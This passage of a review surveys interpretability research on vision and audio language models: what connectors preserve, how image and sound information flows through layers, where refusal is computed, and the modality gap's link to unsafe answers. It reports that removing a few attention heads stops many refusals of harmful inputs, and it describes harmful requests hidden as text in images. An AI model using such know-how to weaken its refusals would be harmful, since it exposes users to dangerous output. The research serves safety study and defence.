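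A vector's neighbours can change without any information being lost. For example, stretching a space along one axis can change which points are closest, but anyone who knows the stretch can undo it. The authors therefore tested whether the vectors had become less useful by using them to search a set of bird photographs for others of the same species. The table shows how often at least one of the five closest photographs was of the right species. It also gives two results from their other test, reconstruction, on photographs from the COCO collection.

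| Model | Neighbours kept (birds) | Right species, before connector | Right species, after | Reconstruction error | Caption score, worst-reconstructed quarter | Caption score, best-reconstructed quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% | 0.087 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 0.796 | 40.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 1.069 | 12.5 | 13.6 |

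The search became somewhat worse after the connector in LLaVA and Idefics2. In Qwen2.5-VL it became more than twice as good, although this connector rearranges the neighbours most. The paper suggests this may be because Qwen2.5-VL's developers kept training the encoder with the rest of the model, so its output works best after the connector has processed it. LLaVA's encoder stayed fixed. Low neighbour overlap alone is therefore poor evidence that information was lost.

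For the reconstruction test, they trained a network f for each model to recover the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The error for patch i is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one:

Lᵢ = ‖vᵢ − f(C(v))ᵢ‖²

A large error means f could not recover what the encoder represented at that place in the image. Mapping these errors shows where detail may have been lost, which a single score for the whole image can't show.

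In LLaVA and Idefics2, images with larger errors tended to get worse captions. The correlation was weak for LLaVA (−0.08 on COCO) and stronger for Idefics2 (−0.21). Qwen2.5-VL showed no correlation.

The same paper also used VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people with questions about them, in which annotators have marked the part of the image that contains the answer. LLaVA answered less accurately when the error was large in the marked part, but not when it was large elsewhere. For Idefics2, larger errors anywhere in the image were associated with worse answers, while Qwen2.5-VL again showed no clear relation. In one photograph, a user asked for the fifth number, which was 8, and LLaVA answered 18. Patches showing the fifth number were among the ten with the largest errors.

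LLaVA's results on the marked regions are the best evidence here that a connector's losses cause wrong answers, because blurring the whole photograph evenly would not produce that pattern. But the evidence is only correlational. Small or unusual lettering, for example, might be hard for both the reconstruction network and the backbone, even if the connector passes it on intact.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell a loss in the connector from a weakness in the reconstruction network, and one of their checks suggests that this is a serious problem. For LLaVA, a simple network with 27 million parameters had an error of about 0.05 on VizWiz, while a transformer with 40 million parameters, trained on the same vectors, had an error of 0.24. They used transformers for both Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the much larger errors for those models may partly reflect the choice of network.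 Because the vectors were scaled by their standard deviation, an error near 1 may mean that the network did little better than predicting the average vector. Qwen2.5-VL's connector is very unlikely to have destroyed that much information, since its output works well for finding birds.

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closer to the before-and-after probe in *SAVERA*. They joined the vision encoder DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna-7B with their own connector, which they call a bridge, and tested five kinds of visual information on both sides of it. Scores fell from 66.6% to 59.8% for recognising objects and from 76.1% to 65.5% for spatial relations. Counting, locating patches and grouping similar images also became less accurate.

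Shen and colleagues then gave the language model a correction computed partly from the original encoder vectors. With this correction, 9.1% of the model's captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 11.4% when the correction left out those vectors. The encoder's output therefore seems to contain useful information that the bridge alone does not pass on, though the effect is modest. The size of the loss may differ in the connectors of widely used models, because Shen and colleagues trained their bridge only on captioned images and it first converts the vectors into a sparse code.

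### What a vision encoder contributes

Encoder-free models raise a related question, because they have no encoder output to compare with. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much an image helps a model to predict the text that accompanies it. They gave the model the real image, a uniform grey one, and a version of the real image cut into small squares and shuffled. The prediction loss L is lower when the model predicts the text better. The part of the improvement that depends on the arrangement of the image is

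layout information = L(shuffled) − L(real)

In one experiment, researchers trained a small, 323-million-parameter language model to take in patches of pixels through one linear step. On images of documents, the model gained 0.06 nats of layout information (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.70 nats when it had a fixed, pretrained encoder in front. When the images were shuffled, the two versions predicted the text almost equally well on five of six types of image, so the encoder's advantage came almost entirely from the arrangement of the image, and above all from reading text. Seeing the document raised accuracy on digits in the answers from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only about 2 to 3 points without it.

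This matters for safety because harmful requests can be written as text in an image. The gap has mostly closed for large encoder-free models. On the same documents, the layout information is 0.53 to 0.76 nats in Gemma-4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, and 0.65 to 0.82 nats in recent models with an encoder. The study did not test whether any of these models recognise harmful content.

### What a voice carries besides words

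A transcript leaves out much that matters for safety. A whisper or a laugh can change what a sentence means, and a question about sleeping pills calls for more care if the speaker sounds desperate. Background speech can show that other people are listening, as in the recordings from *VoxSafeBench*. The speaker's age matters too, since a model can give an adult instructions for mending a broken lamp but should tell a child that this is a job for a grown-up.

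In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced speaking style through four audio models. They used Expresso, a dataset in which the same speakers say the same sentences in different styles, so a probe can't infer the style from the words. The seven styles they chose were confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. The probes had to identify the style of a speaker who was not in the training data, and random guessing would give 14.3% accuracy.

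One of the four, Whisper-large-v2, is a speech recogniser used as a baseline. Its developers trained it only to produce text, but a probe on its encoder identified the style 83.5% of the time at the best layer tested, so such a network can evidently retain a good deal about how someone said the words.

For the other three models, the authors also asked for a transcript and a brief description of the speaker's tone, and sorted the descriptions by keyword. The table gives the percentage correct at each stage.

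| Stage | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, best layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Connector | 78.5 | 81.3 | – |
| Backbone, first layer | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Backbone, middle | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Last layer | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| Tone described in the answer | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

In Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy is only about 4 points lower after the connector than at the encoder's best layer. Some of this drop may occur inside the encoder, because its best layer comes well before its last. Whisper's accuracy, for instance, falls by 2 points between those two layers. Qwen2-Audio's connector is also a single linear step from width 1,280 to 4,096, which normally preserves everything a linear probe can read.

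Koduru and colleagues trained small non-linear probes at 19 important layers to check whether their linear probes had missed anything. The non-linear probes did no better, with differences between −4.1 and +0.4 points. But the similarity between the vectors for different styles changed sharply at the connector, much as the neighbours of images do in *Lost in Embeddings*. A researcher who looked only at similarity would have concluded that the connector had a large effect on style.

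The big loss in Qwen2-Audio comes at the end, where the style is readable with 79% accuracy in the last layer but the model describes it correctly only 20% of the time. It recognised 1.2% of whispers, while Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9%. The answers also depend on the wording to very different degrees. The authors measure this with a ratio:

leakage = NMI(tone, words) / (NMI(tone, words) + NMI(tone, style))

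NMI is mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1, and "tone" is the tone the model reports. A ratio near 1 means the description follows the words and not the voice. The ratio was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Both figures are inflated because there are far more sentences than styles. After the authors sorted the sentences into seven groups, the ratios were still far apart, at 0.79 and 0.02. When speakers said "Go to hell!", Chroma described the tone as angry in all seven styles, including laughter.

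The two Qwen models have nearly the same encoder, so the authors attribute the difference to training. Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, which would favor retaining information about how a voice sounds. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, including their connectors. The measured accuracy of the descriptions also depends on which keywords count as correct. Qwen2.5-Omni described some sad voices as "sleepy", which was scored as wrong but suggests that the model detected the slow, quiet speech.

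The paper also describes an attempt to improve Qwen2-Audio by retraining only its connector to make the style easier to read and the words harder to read. The leakage ratio stayed at 0.98. The paper concludes that a linear connector cannot separate style from content when the encoder has mixed them. A simpler explanation may be that the connector was already passing on the style and the backbone was ignoring it.

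In Chroma, accuracy falls from 85.3% in the encoder to 57.2% where the backbone begins, but between these two points is another language model, with 36 layers, that the authors did not probe. They skipped it because its vectors for different styles were nearly identical, although Whisper's were too, and there the style was easy to read. Accuracy then recovers to 79.9% within the backbone. Later layers cannot invent the style of a voice, so the information must have reached the backbone in a form that the probes missed. It may have been in the order of the vectors, which averaging over time removes, or in another part of the input.

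### A child's voice

In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence on a feature that should change an answer, in this case the speaker's age. They wrote 70 questions on seven topics, such as electricity, medicine and fire, that are fine for an adult but risky for an unsupervised child. The wording doesn't reveal the speaker's age. They produced each question in synthetic child and adult voices, and counted how often the answer suited the speaker, for example by telling a child to get help from an adult.

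With the child's voice, Qwen2.5-Omni gave a suitable answer to 5 of the 70 questions and Kimi-Audio to 3. Yet probes on the audio positions in layers 0 to 6 of both backbones predicted the speaker's age, gender and emotion well. Their accuracy fell from layer 7 onwards. These layers come after the connector, so the connector must have passed the information on. With only 11 child voices and 11 adult ones, the probes may have learned to recognise some individual speakers. But after the backbones were fine-tuned with the encoders fixed, both models answered more than 97% of the child's questions suitably, so something in the backbone's input must have distinguished the children from the adults.

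Yang and colleagues did not probe the encoder or the connector's output directly. Their results show that enough information about age gets through, but they don't show how much the connector removed.

Gemma-4 12B, which has no separate encoder, also passes on much of the information in a voice. Rahul and colleagues probed it on 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Probes could detect the speaker's gender almost perfectly from the first layers. They could identify which of the known speakers was talking with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6, but only at about chance level in the last layer. Speech sounds, such as individual vowels and consonants, were barely detectable in the vectors that enter the backbone and became most detectable around layer 11. Because the first layers of such a model do the work of an encoder, a low probe score at the input is weak evidence that information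 is missing. The recordings were clean, and the study did not include emotion, age or background sound.

### Is the connector the bottleneck?

The connector bottleneck hypothesis is that models answer harmful images because the connector fails to pass on what makes them harmful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Risk Awareness Injection*. They measured how close Qwen2-VL's image vectors are to the backbone's own vectors for words such as "violence" and "illegal". Harmful images that the model answered were further from these words than images it refused. The researchers attribute the greater distance to the connector.

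Wang and colleagues' measurements do not fit this explanation very well. The difference between the two groups is marginal in the early layers, right after the connector, then grows with depth and is largest in the last layer. This suggests that the backbone produces much of the difference, although it could be amplifying a small one already present. They also measured nothing before the connector, so they cannot show that it removed anything. An image vector can represent a weapon without lying close to the vector for the word "violence". They found that adding the word vectors to a few image vectors reduces harmful answers, but this shows only that the backbone responds to such a signal.

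Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, ran a more direct test using a feature that matters for physical safety, the distance between a worker and an excavator. To study why image models raise false alarms, Zhou made 355 pairs of construction scenes by pasting the same worker close to the machine in one image and well away from it in the other, then asked whether each scene was hazardous. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly called 74% of the distant scenes hazardous.

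Zhou then trained probes at the connector and at every layer of the encoder and backbone. Both images of a pair went into the same data split, so that a probe could not succeed by remembering the scene. At the connector, a probe for the presence of a worker reached an AUROC of 1.000. Probes were less accurate at distinguishing near workers from far ones. Their AUROC was at most about 0.70 in the encoder and rose to 0.82 at layer 21 of the backbone, while the model's own answers reached only 0.68. In 154 of the 263 false alarms, the probes correctly detected the worker, the machine and the distance between them. They failed to detect the worker or the machine in only 22. Most of the false alarms therefore seem to arise after the connector.

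The probe's perfect score for the worker may reflect differences in style or quality, because the photographs without a worker appear to come from a different collection than those with one. When Zhou asked the model directly, it confirmed the worker in only 62% of the edited scenes. The distance probe did no better than chance on unedited photographs (AUROC 0.52). *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) warns that researchers often report a safety probe's accuracy without establishing that the probe relies on the context rather than on simpler properties of the image.

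These studies report scores both before and after a production model's connector for only one feature that plausibly bears on safety, speaking style, and the loss is small. For a child's voice, there is evidence only from after the connector. The larger losses are in general features, such as a bird's species or the objects in a scene and their positions, but these could also matter for safety. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday situations, found that replacing images with captions improved safety little or not at all, partly because the danger often lies in small visual details that captions leave out. A connector that blurs such details could cause the same problem, but none of these studies shows that one does.

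None of them compares how well a probe detects harmful content before and after a connector. Such a test would need harmful and harmless images that otherwise match, such as the same kitchen with a bottle of bleach next to either a baby's cup or a bucket. Even then, a probe for harm may score low after the connector when the connector has passed on both the bleach and the cup, because the harm lies in the relation between them, which the backbone can work out later. That low score would not indicate a fault in the connector, so probing for the bleach and the cup separately would be more informative.

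This test would not show whether a weaker version of the hypothesis is true, in which the connector preserves the bleach and the cup well enough for a probe to detect them but represents them in a way that does not trigger the refusals the backbone learned from text. To detect that fault, researchers have to compare images with text that describes the same thing. To find out whether refusal depends on the connector's output, they have to change that output and see how the model responds.

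## Following image and audio information through the language model's layers

After passing through the connector, information must travel from the image or audio positions to the last position, where the model begins its answer. Researchers trace this path by blocking attention between chosen groups of positions and measuring how much worse the answer gets. Nearly all of this work uses harmless questions, so it shows how models use images and recordings in general, but its implications for refusal are less certain.

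### Attention blocking

In each layer, position *i* gives a weight to itself and to every earlier position. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much position *i* takes from each. They come from scores:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Setting sᵢⱼ to −∞ makes the attention weight zero, so position *i* receives no information directly from position *j* in that layer. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and researchers block this connection in all of them at once.

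Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.2 to the image, 0.3 to the question and 0.5 to everything else. Blocking the image raises the other two weights to 0.375 and 0.625. The answer could then change because the image has no weight or because the rest of the input has more.

If researchers blocked only one layer, the layers around it might carry the same information. They therefore block a window of layers, often nine, and slide it through the network. For each window they compare the probability of the correct answer with and without the block:

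change = 100 × (p_blocked − p_normal) / p_normal

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.56, the change is −30%. A large drop means the answer depends on that connection in those layers, but a small drop is harder to interpret because the information may reach the answer by another route. The window also makes the location less precise, since a result plotted at layer 4 comes from blocking layers 0 to 8.

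### From the image to the question to the answer

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (CVPR 2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied this method to four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, with about 920 examples per type. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

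Blocking attention from the question positions to the image reduced the probability of the correct answer the most. The probability fell by about 60% on average when the blocked windows were centred on roughly layers 0 to 4. A second drop occurred near layer 10, averaging about 21% for four of the question types and less for the two that involved comparison or logic.

To find out what information was moving, they separated the image patches showing the objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the relevant patches caused most of the second. The lower layers therefore seem to add general information about the whole image to the question, and somewhat later layers seem to add details of the relevant objects.

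The result then moves from the question to the last position. Blocking this step in the middle layers reduced the probability by up to 30% for questions such as whether a door was made of wood or metal, and by less for the other question types. Blocking the direct flow of information from the image to the last position made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which uses the model's output step to convert a vector from an intermediate layer into word probabilities. Around the middle layers, the probability of the correct answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. The answer first appeared in lower case ("up"), and the later layers mostly changed it to the capitalised form ("Up").

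These results describe only successful answers, on question types that the researchers chose and the models handled well. If information from harmful images takes the same route, it could get lost either between the image and question positions or between the question positions and the last position. A probe for harm at the question positions would help distinguish these cases.

### Which layers need the image

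In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) set the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time in seven models, which they tested on six sets of questions about images. Accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the vectors at a few specific layers, which were in similar places across the models. Zeroing them after layers 18 to 20 mostly made little difference.

In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, however, accuracy dropped again at a late layer, such as layer 29. Song and colleagues call this a "review", in which the model returns to the image before answering. They did not see this in Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL.

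Zeroing the image a few layers before layer 29 did less harm than zeroing it at layer 29, which gives reason to doubt this interpretation. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so the earlier zeroing should have left almost nothing to review at layer 29. This result makes sense only if the original vectors return after the zeroed layer, or if zeroing at layer 29 disrupts something other than the use of the image.

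*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes video with sound, attention from the last position to the video rises sharply at layer 31. Most of this attention goes to attention sinks, a few positions with unusually large vectors that attract attention whatever they represent. When the researchers blocked all text positions from attending to the video and sound from layer 31 onwards, accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 42.2% without this block. High attention to an image or video is therefore weak evidence that the model is using it.

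In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) combined attention blocking with layer skipping. They carried the image vectors unchanged past a range of layers and blocked text tokens from attending to them in those layers. Skipping the first six layers preserved more than 90% of the benefit of having an image. Skipping a five-layer window did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Removing the image at the end of the network did not affect performance, even in LLaVA, which is further evidence against a late review.

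On text-only tasks, by contrast, performance fell almost to chance when they skipped just a few early layers. They suggest that early layers assemble pieces of words into concepts, a step that images largely bypass.

The small effect of the first six layers can be consistent with the 60% drop in the LLaVA experiments because the two studies measured different things. An answer's probability can fall by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, and still be the highest, so accuracy can stay the same. The nine-layer windows also reached further into the network, and Zhang and colleagues found less early transfer in the 7B model than in the 13B one.

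Palacios and colleagues then tested whether training the middle layers is enough for a model to learn to use images. They repeated the main visual training of LLaVA-1.5-7B but changed only the connector and layers 6 to 16 of the backbone. This model reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's performance. Training the other layers instead gave 93.7%, even though there are almost twice as many of them. The difference was smaller in OneVision-4B, with 100.4% for the middle layers and 98.0% for the others. Training the middle layers therefore works best, but a model can also learn much of this through the other layers.

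### The route for sound

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that sound and video information follows the same route as image information when a model answers questions about videos. It enters the question positions in the middle layers and reaches the last position in later layers. How much of the information came from the sound depended on the question.

The closest counterpart for audio alone is *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* by Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026). They gave Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni multiple-choice questions about recordings and blocked the flow of information between parts of the input, nine layers at a time. Blocking the flow from the audio to the answer options hurt performance most around layers 8 to 12 of 32 in Qwen2-Audio and layers 10 to 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

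Next they blocked the step from the options to the answer. This had little effect until they trained the models on 19,480 questions chosen to require listening. After training, blocking this step caused a clear drop around layers 18 to 22 in Qwen2-Audio and 20 to 27 in Qwen2.5-Omni. On a benchmark designed to prevent guessing from the text, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.4%. Before training, the sound evidently reached the options but contributed little to the choice between them.

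That explanation fits Qwen2.5-Omni better than Qwen2-Audio. In Qwen2-Audio, blocking the correct option lowered the probability of the right answer even before training, while blocking the wrong options raised it. These effects partly canceled out when Cho and colleagues blocked all the options together.

The route also depends on the task. *Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared transcription with question answering in four audio models. Transcribed words depended mainly on reading the audio positions directly, but when the models answered questions, blocking the path through the typed prompt usually did more damage than blocking the direct path.

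Zhang and colleagues also joined two clips into one recording. Audio-Flamingo-Next could identify a spoken command in a single clip 96.7% of the time, but scored only 43.7% on questions about the commands in a joined recording, though these questions were harder because some asked about order. Its transcriptions of joined speech barely got worse. A probe on the prompt positions still identified the commands with up to 80.5% accuracy, so the information had reached those positions. Zhang and colleagues caution that they blocked attention only on standard questions, not on the ones where joining the clips caused errors.

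Not all audio studies found that the text positions are the main route. *AudioLens* (2025) found that models were much worse at identifying properties of a recording when the last position had no direct access to the audio. A spoken harmful request may come with no typed question, so its route could be closer to the one for transcription, but none of these studies tested that case.

Even when a model has information about a sound, a conflicting picture can keep that information out of the answer. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, swapped the soundtracks of videos and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe the picture and sound. Its descriptions of the sound scored 23%, compared with 60% for normal videos. Yet the words decoded from the audio positions with the logit lens captured 61.4% of the sounds. Blocking the flow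 of video information to the answer in deeper layers improved the descriptions of the sound. The model could omit an off-screen siren from its answer in this way, even though the encoder and connector had passed on the information.

### Does the safety check come too early?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, propose that image models are less safe than their backbones because the computation behind refusal takes place before the backbone has identified what an image shows. A model could then answer a harmful request that it later represents correctly. They divide processing into safety perception, semantic understanding and expression in words, and try to locate each stage in MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B.

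To locate safety perception, researchers ran 100 harmful inputs that a model had refused, removed one attention head at a time, and measured how far each removal rotated the main direction of the final layer's activations. They repeated this with 100 harmless inputs and ruled out heads that were important for both sets. The remaining heads were mostly in earlier layers. With the top five removed, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped refusing 59% of the harmful inputs it had previously refused, and MiniGPT-v2 stopped refusing 67%.

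To examine understanding, the researchers plotted the activations at the last position with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, separate around layer 15, and mixed again in later layers.

To measure expression, they applied the logit lens and counted how many of the five most likely tokens were readable words. The share of readable words rose steadily after layer 15 in LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. They treated these as the layers where understanding is most developed and paired them with safety layers 13 and 17.

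This evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it looks, because an early head can affect refusal without being part of a safety check, for instance by helping to identify what the user is asking for. The researchers also detected refusals by keywords, so they would count nonsense from a damaged model as a harmful answer. Removing other heads from the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

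The t-SNE maps may partly separate lettering from photographs, because the harmful and harmless inputs came from different collections and one of the harmful collections consists entirely of requests written in images. The words that the logit lens produces are also a poor measure of understanding. Palacios and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the correct answer several layers before the logit lens could. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B depended most on the image around layer 8, well before the safety layer at 13.

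The paired layers are only one or two layers apart, partly because Wang and colleagues chose the safety layer closest to the understanding layer for their repair. The repair projects the vectors at the safety layer onto those from the understanding layer. A small classifier then takes the model's output scores and triggers a refusal if it predicts harm. On MM-SafetyBench, this method cut LLaVA's rate of harmful answers from 97.9% to 0.6%.

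Most of that improvement doesn't depend on correcting the timing. The same kind of classifier identified 97.5% of these inputs without the projection and 99.4% with it. The projection helped much more on VLGuard, another safety benchmark, where it raised accuracy from 59.2% to 94.4%. But in Qwen-VL, projecting onto vectors from layer 7, long before understanding was supposed to develop, still gave an overall accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 98.5% for layer 18.

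Attention blocking could test the hypothesis directly. Researchers would use requests that are harmful only because of the image, and block attention from text tokens to image tokens in the layers after the supposed safety check. If the model then refused less often, its refusals must have depended on image information that reached the text tokens after the check, and the hypothesis would be wrong. If it refused just as often but described the images less accurately, the hypothesis would gain support.

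Some results count against the strongest version of this claim, that early layers determine whether the model refuses. When Gupta and Chakraborty told image models to abstain if unsure, the activations shifted towards abstention in the late layers. Their test concerned missing evidence rather than harm, but it suggests that late layers can still turn an answer into a refusal. In audio models, Foo and Lee found that refusal depends most on middle-to-late layers, with a peak at layers 15 to 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

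The audio result does not directly contradict the finding about early heads. Removing a head tests whether later computation depends on that head's output, while removing the refusal direction at a layer tests whether refusal still depends on the signal there. Both results would be correct if an early head helped produce a signal that later layers use, but neither shows where the model computes refusal.

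In Qwen2.5-Omni, at least, the layers where refusal depends most on this direction come at the end of, or just after, the layers where sound most influences the answer options. This makes it unlikely that a safety check finishes before the model has processed the sound, though refusal was measured on spoken harmful requests and the influence of sound on multiple-choice questions. There is no equivalent pair of measurements for an image model.

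## Measuring the gap between modalities and its link to unsafe answers

A model can fail to refuse a harmful image even when information about the image reaches the right layer, if that information arrives in an unfamiliar form. Image vectors and word vectors tend to occupy separate regions of their shared space, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this gap makes multimodal models unsafe. On this account, the backbone learned to refuse when its activations were in the text region, and an image moves them out of that region. If this is right, models with a larger gap should give more harmful answers, and shrinking the gap should make a model safer.

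### Two measures of the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, discovered the gap in contrastive models such as CLIP, which have an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. They scale every vector to length 1 and subtract the average text vector from the average image vector:

g = μ(image) − μ(text)

The length of g is the size of the gap. In CLIP it is 0.82, and the largest possible value is 2.

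Suppose a photograph of a dog has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and one of a cat has (0.6, 0.8), while their captions have (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The averages are (0.7, 0.7) for the images and (0.7, −0.7) for the captions, so g = (0, 1.4) and the gap is 1.4. The dog photograph is 0.28 from the cat photograph but 1.2 from its own caption. Swapping the two captions would leave the gap at 1.4, because the averages don't depend on which caption belongs to which image.

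This measure also ignores how widely each set of vectors is spread. In *Modality Gap–Driven Subspace Alignment Training Paradigm For Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yu, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a contrastive model from scratch. They found that after they removed the average offset between images and their captions, the remaining differences varied much more in some directions than in others.

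The modality integration rate, or MIR, takes spread into account. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, designed it for the backbone of a multimodal language model. At each layer k they compute a distance between the image vectors (v) and the text vectors (t), then add up the layers and take the logarithm:

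Dₖ = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½)

MIR = log(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K)

The first term of Dₖ is the squared distance between the averages. In the second, Σᵥ and Σₜ are covariance matrices, which describe how each set spreads around its average, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If the vectors were single numbers, the second term would be the squared difference between the two sets' standard deviations, so sets with the same average and standard deviations of 3 and 1 would be at a distance of 4. Huang and colleagues first rescale each layer so that text vectors have an average length of 1, and drop outliers. Despite the name, a higher MIR means that images and text are further apart.

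MIR also does not measure whether images and text match in content. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it barely changed when Huang and colleagues replaced the captions with unrelated news text. They consider this an advantage because they wanted a score for pretraining quality that does not depend on the test data. For a safety diagnosis it is a limitation, because a model could have a low MIR and still place pictures of guns near text about umbrellas.

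The choice of measure can even decide whether the gap appears to grow or shrink. In speech models, *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that speech and text vectors point in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers while the distance between them increases. (In that paper, as in much work on speech, "modality gap" means the difference in performance between spoken and typed input.)

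### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues trace the gap in contrastive models to the start of training. A network with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce two different cones, and the contrastive training objective then keeps them apart.

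In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) simulated training without the conditions that earlier work had blamed for the gap, and a gap still appeared. They attribute it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other explanations, including too little training and captions that omit much of what the image shows.

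A multimodal language model often takes its vision encoder from CLIP, but it places a connector between the encoder and the backbone, so its gap need not be the same. Developers usually begin by training the connector on captioned images to minimise

L = −log P(caption | connector output)

The training objective rewards any output that leads the backbone to the right caption. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that this objective depends only on the model's output and does not require the image's vectors inside the backbone to resemble those of matching text. Huang and colleagues found that in most of the models they measured, the gap is large in the first layers and closes by the middle ones.

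### Gap size and unsafe answers across models

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with larger gaps are less safe. They used 750 harmful typed requests from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a related photograph from the web, and a judge model decided which answers were harmful. The unsafe rate correlated at 0.71 with MIR measured after fine-tuning and at 0.78 with MIR measured after pretraining, the stage in which only the connector learns. Because the two MIR values correlated at 0.93, they conclude that the gap arises in pretraining and persists.

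These correlations are based on very few models. Yang and colleagues report five models but name only four. Their table of MIR values lists five standard checkpoints, shown below with the checkpoint they trained to have a smaller gap. The four LLaVA checkpoints are public, but Yang and colleagues trained ShareGPT4V themselves on a quarter of its original data. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

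| Checkpoint | MIR after pretraining | MIR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| Trained with the gap penalty | 2.27 | 1.85 |

With five independent points, a correlation of 0.71 or stronger would occur by chance about 18% of the time, and one of 0.78 or stronger about 12% of the time. The five standard checkpoints aren't independent, because they all share one architecture, four are versions of the same model, and they have only three different pretraining gaps between them.

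These checkpoints also differ in ways that could affect safety independently of the gap. The 13B models have a larger backbone, and ShareGPT4V was trained on more detailed captions. Huang and colleagues built MIR to track pretraining quality, so a low MIR may simply indicate a better-trained model, which might also be better at refusing.

The claim that the gap persists through fine-tuning needs qualifying too. The two 7B models start from the same pretraining gap of 3.35 and end up 0.72 apart, which is more than the 0.66 that separates the 7B and 13B models after pretraining. How developers fine-tune a model evidently matters as well. (The five standard checkpoints in the table give a correlation of about 0.86 between the two columns, not 0.93, so the published figure may include another model.)

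### The pretraining gap penalty

An experiment that changes the gap and keeps the rest of the model the same is better evidence than a correlation. Yang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to pretraining, the average squared distance between each of an image's m vectors and each of its caption's n word vectors as they enter the backbone:

P = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

Pretraining minimises the sum of the captioning loss and this gap penalty, which is scaled to about the same size. The penalty equals the squared distance between the average image vector and the caption's average word vector, plus the spread of the image vectors, plus the spread of the word vectors. The word vectors are fixed, so the connector can lower the penalty by moving the image vectors towards the average word vector or by making them more alike. Making them more alike would erase detail from the image, and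 only the captioning loss discourages this.

Before the change, image vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B were more than 30 times as far from word vectors as word vectors were from each other. The penalty cut the MIR measured after fine-tuning from 3.81 to 1.85. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers on seven tests. The text-only column is for Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's backbone.

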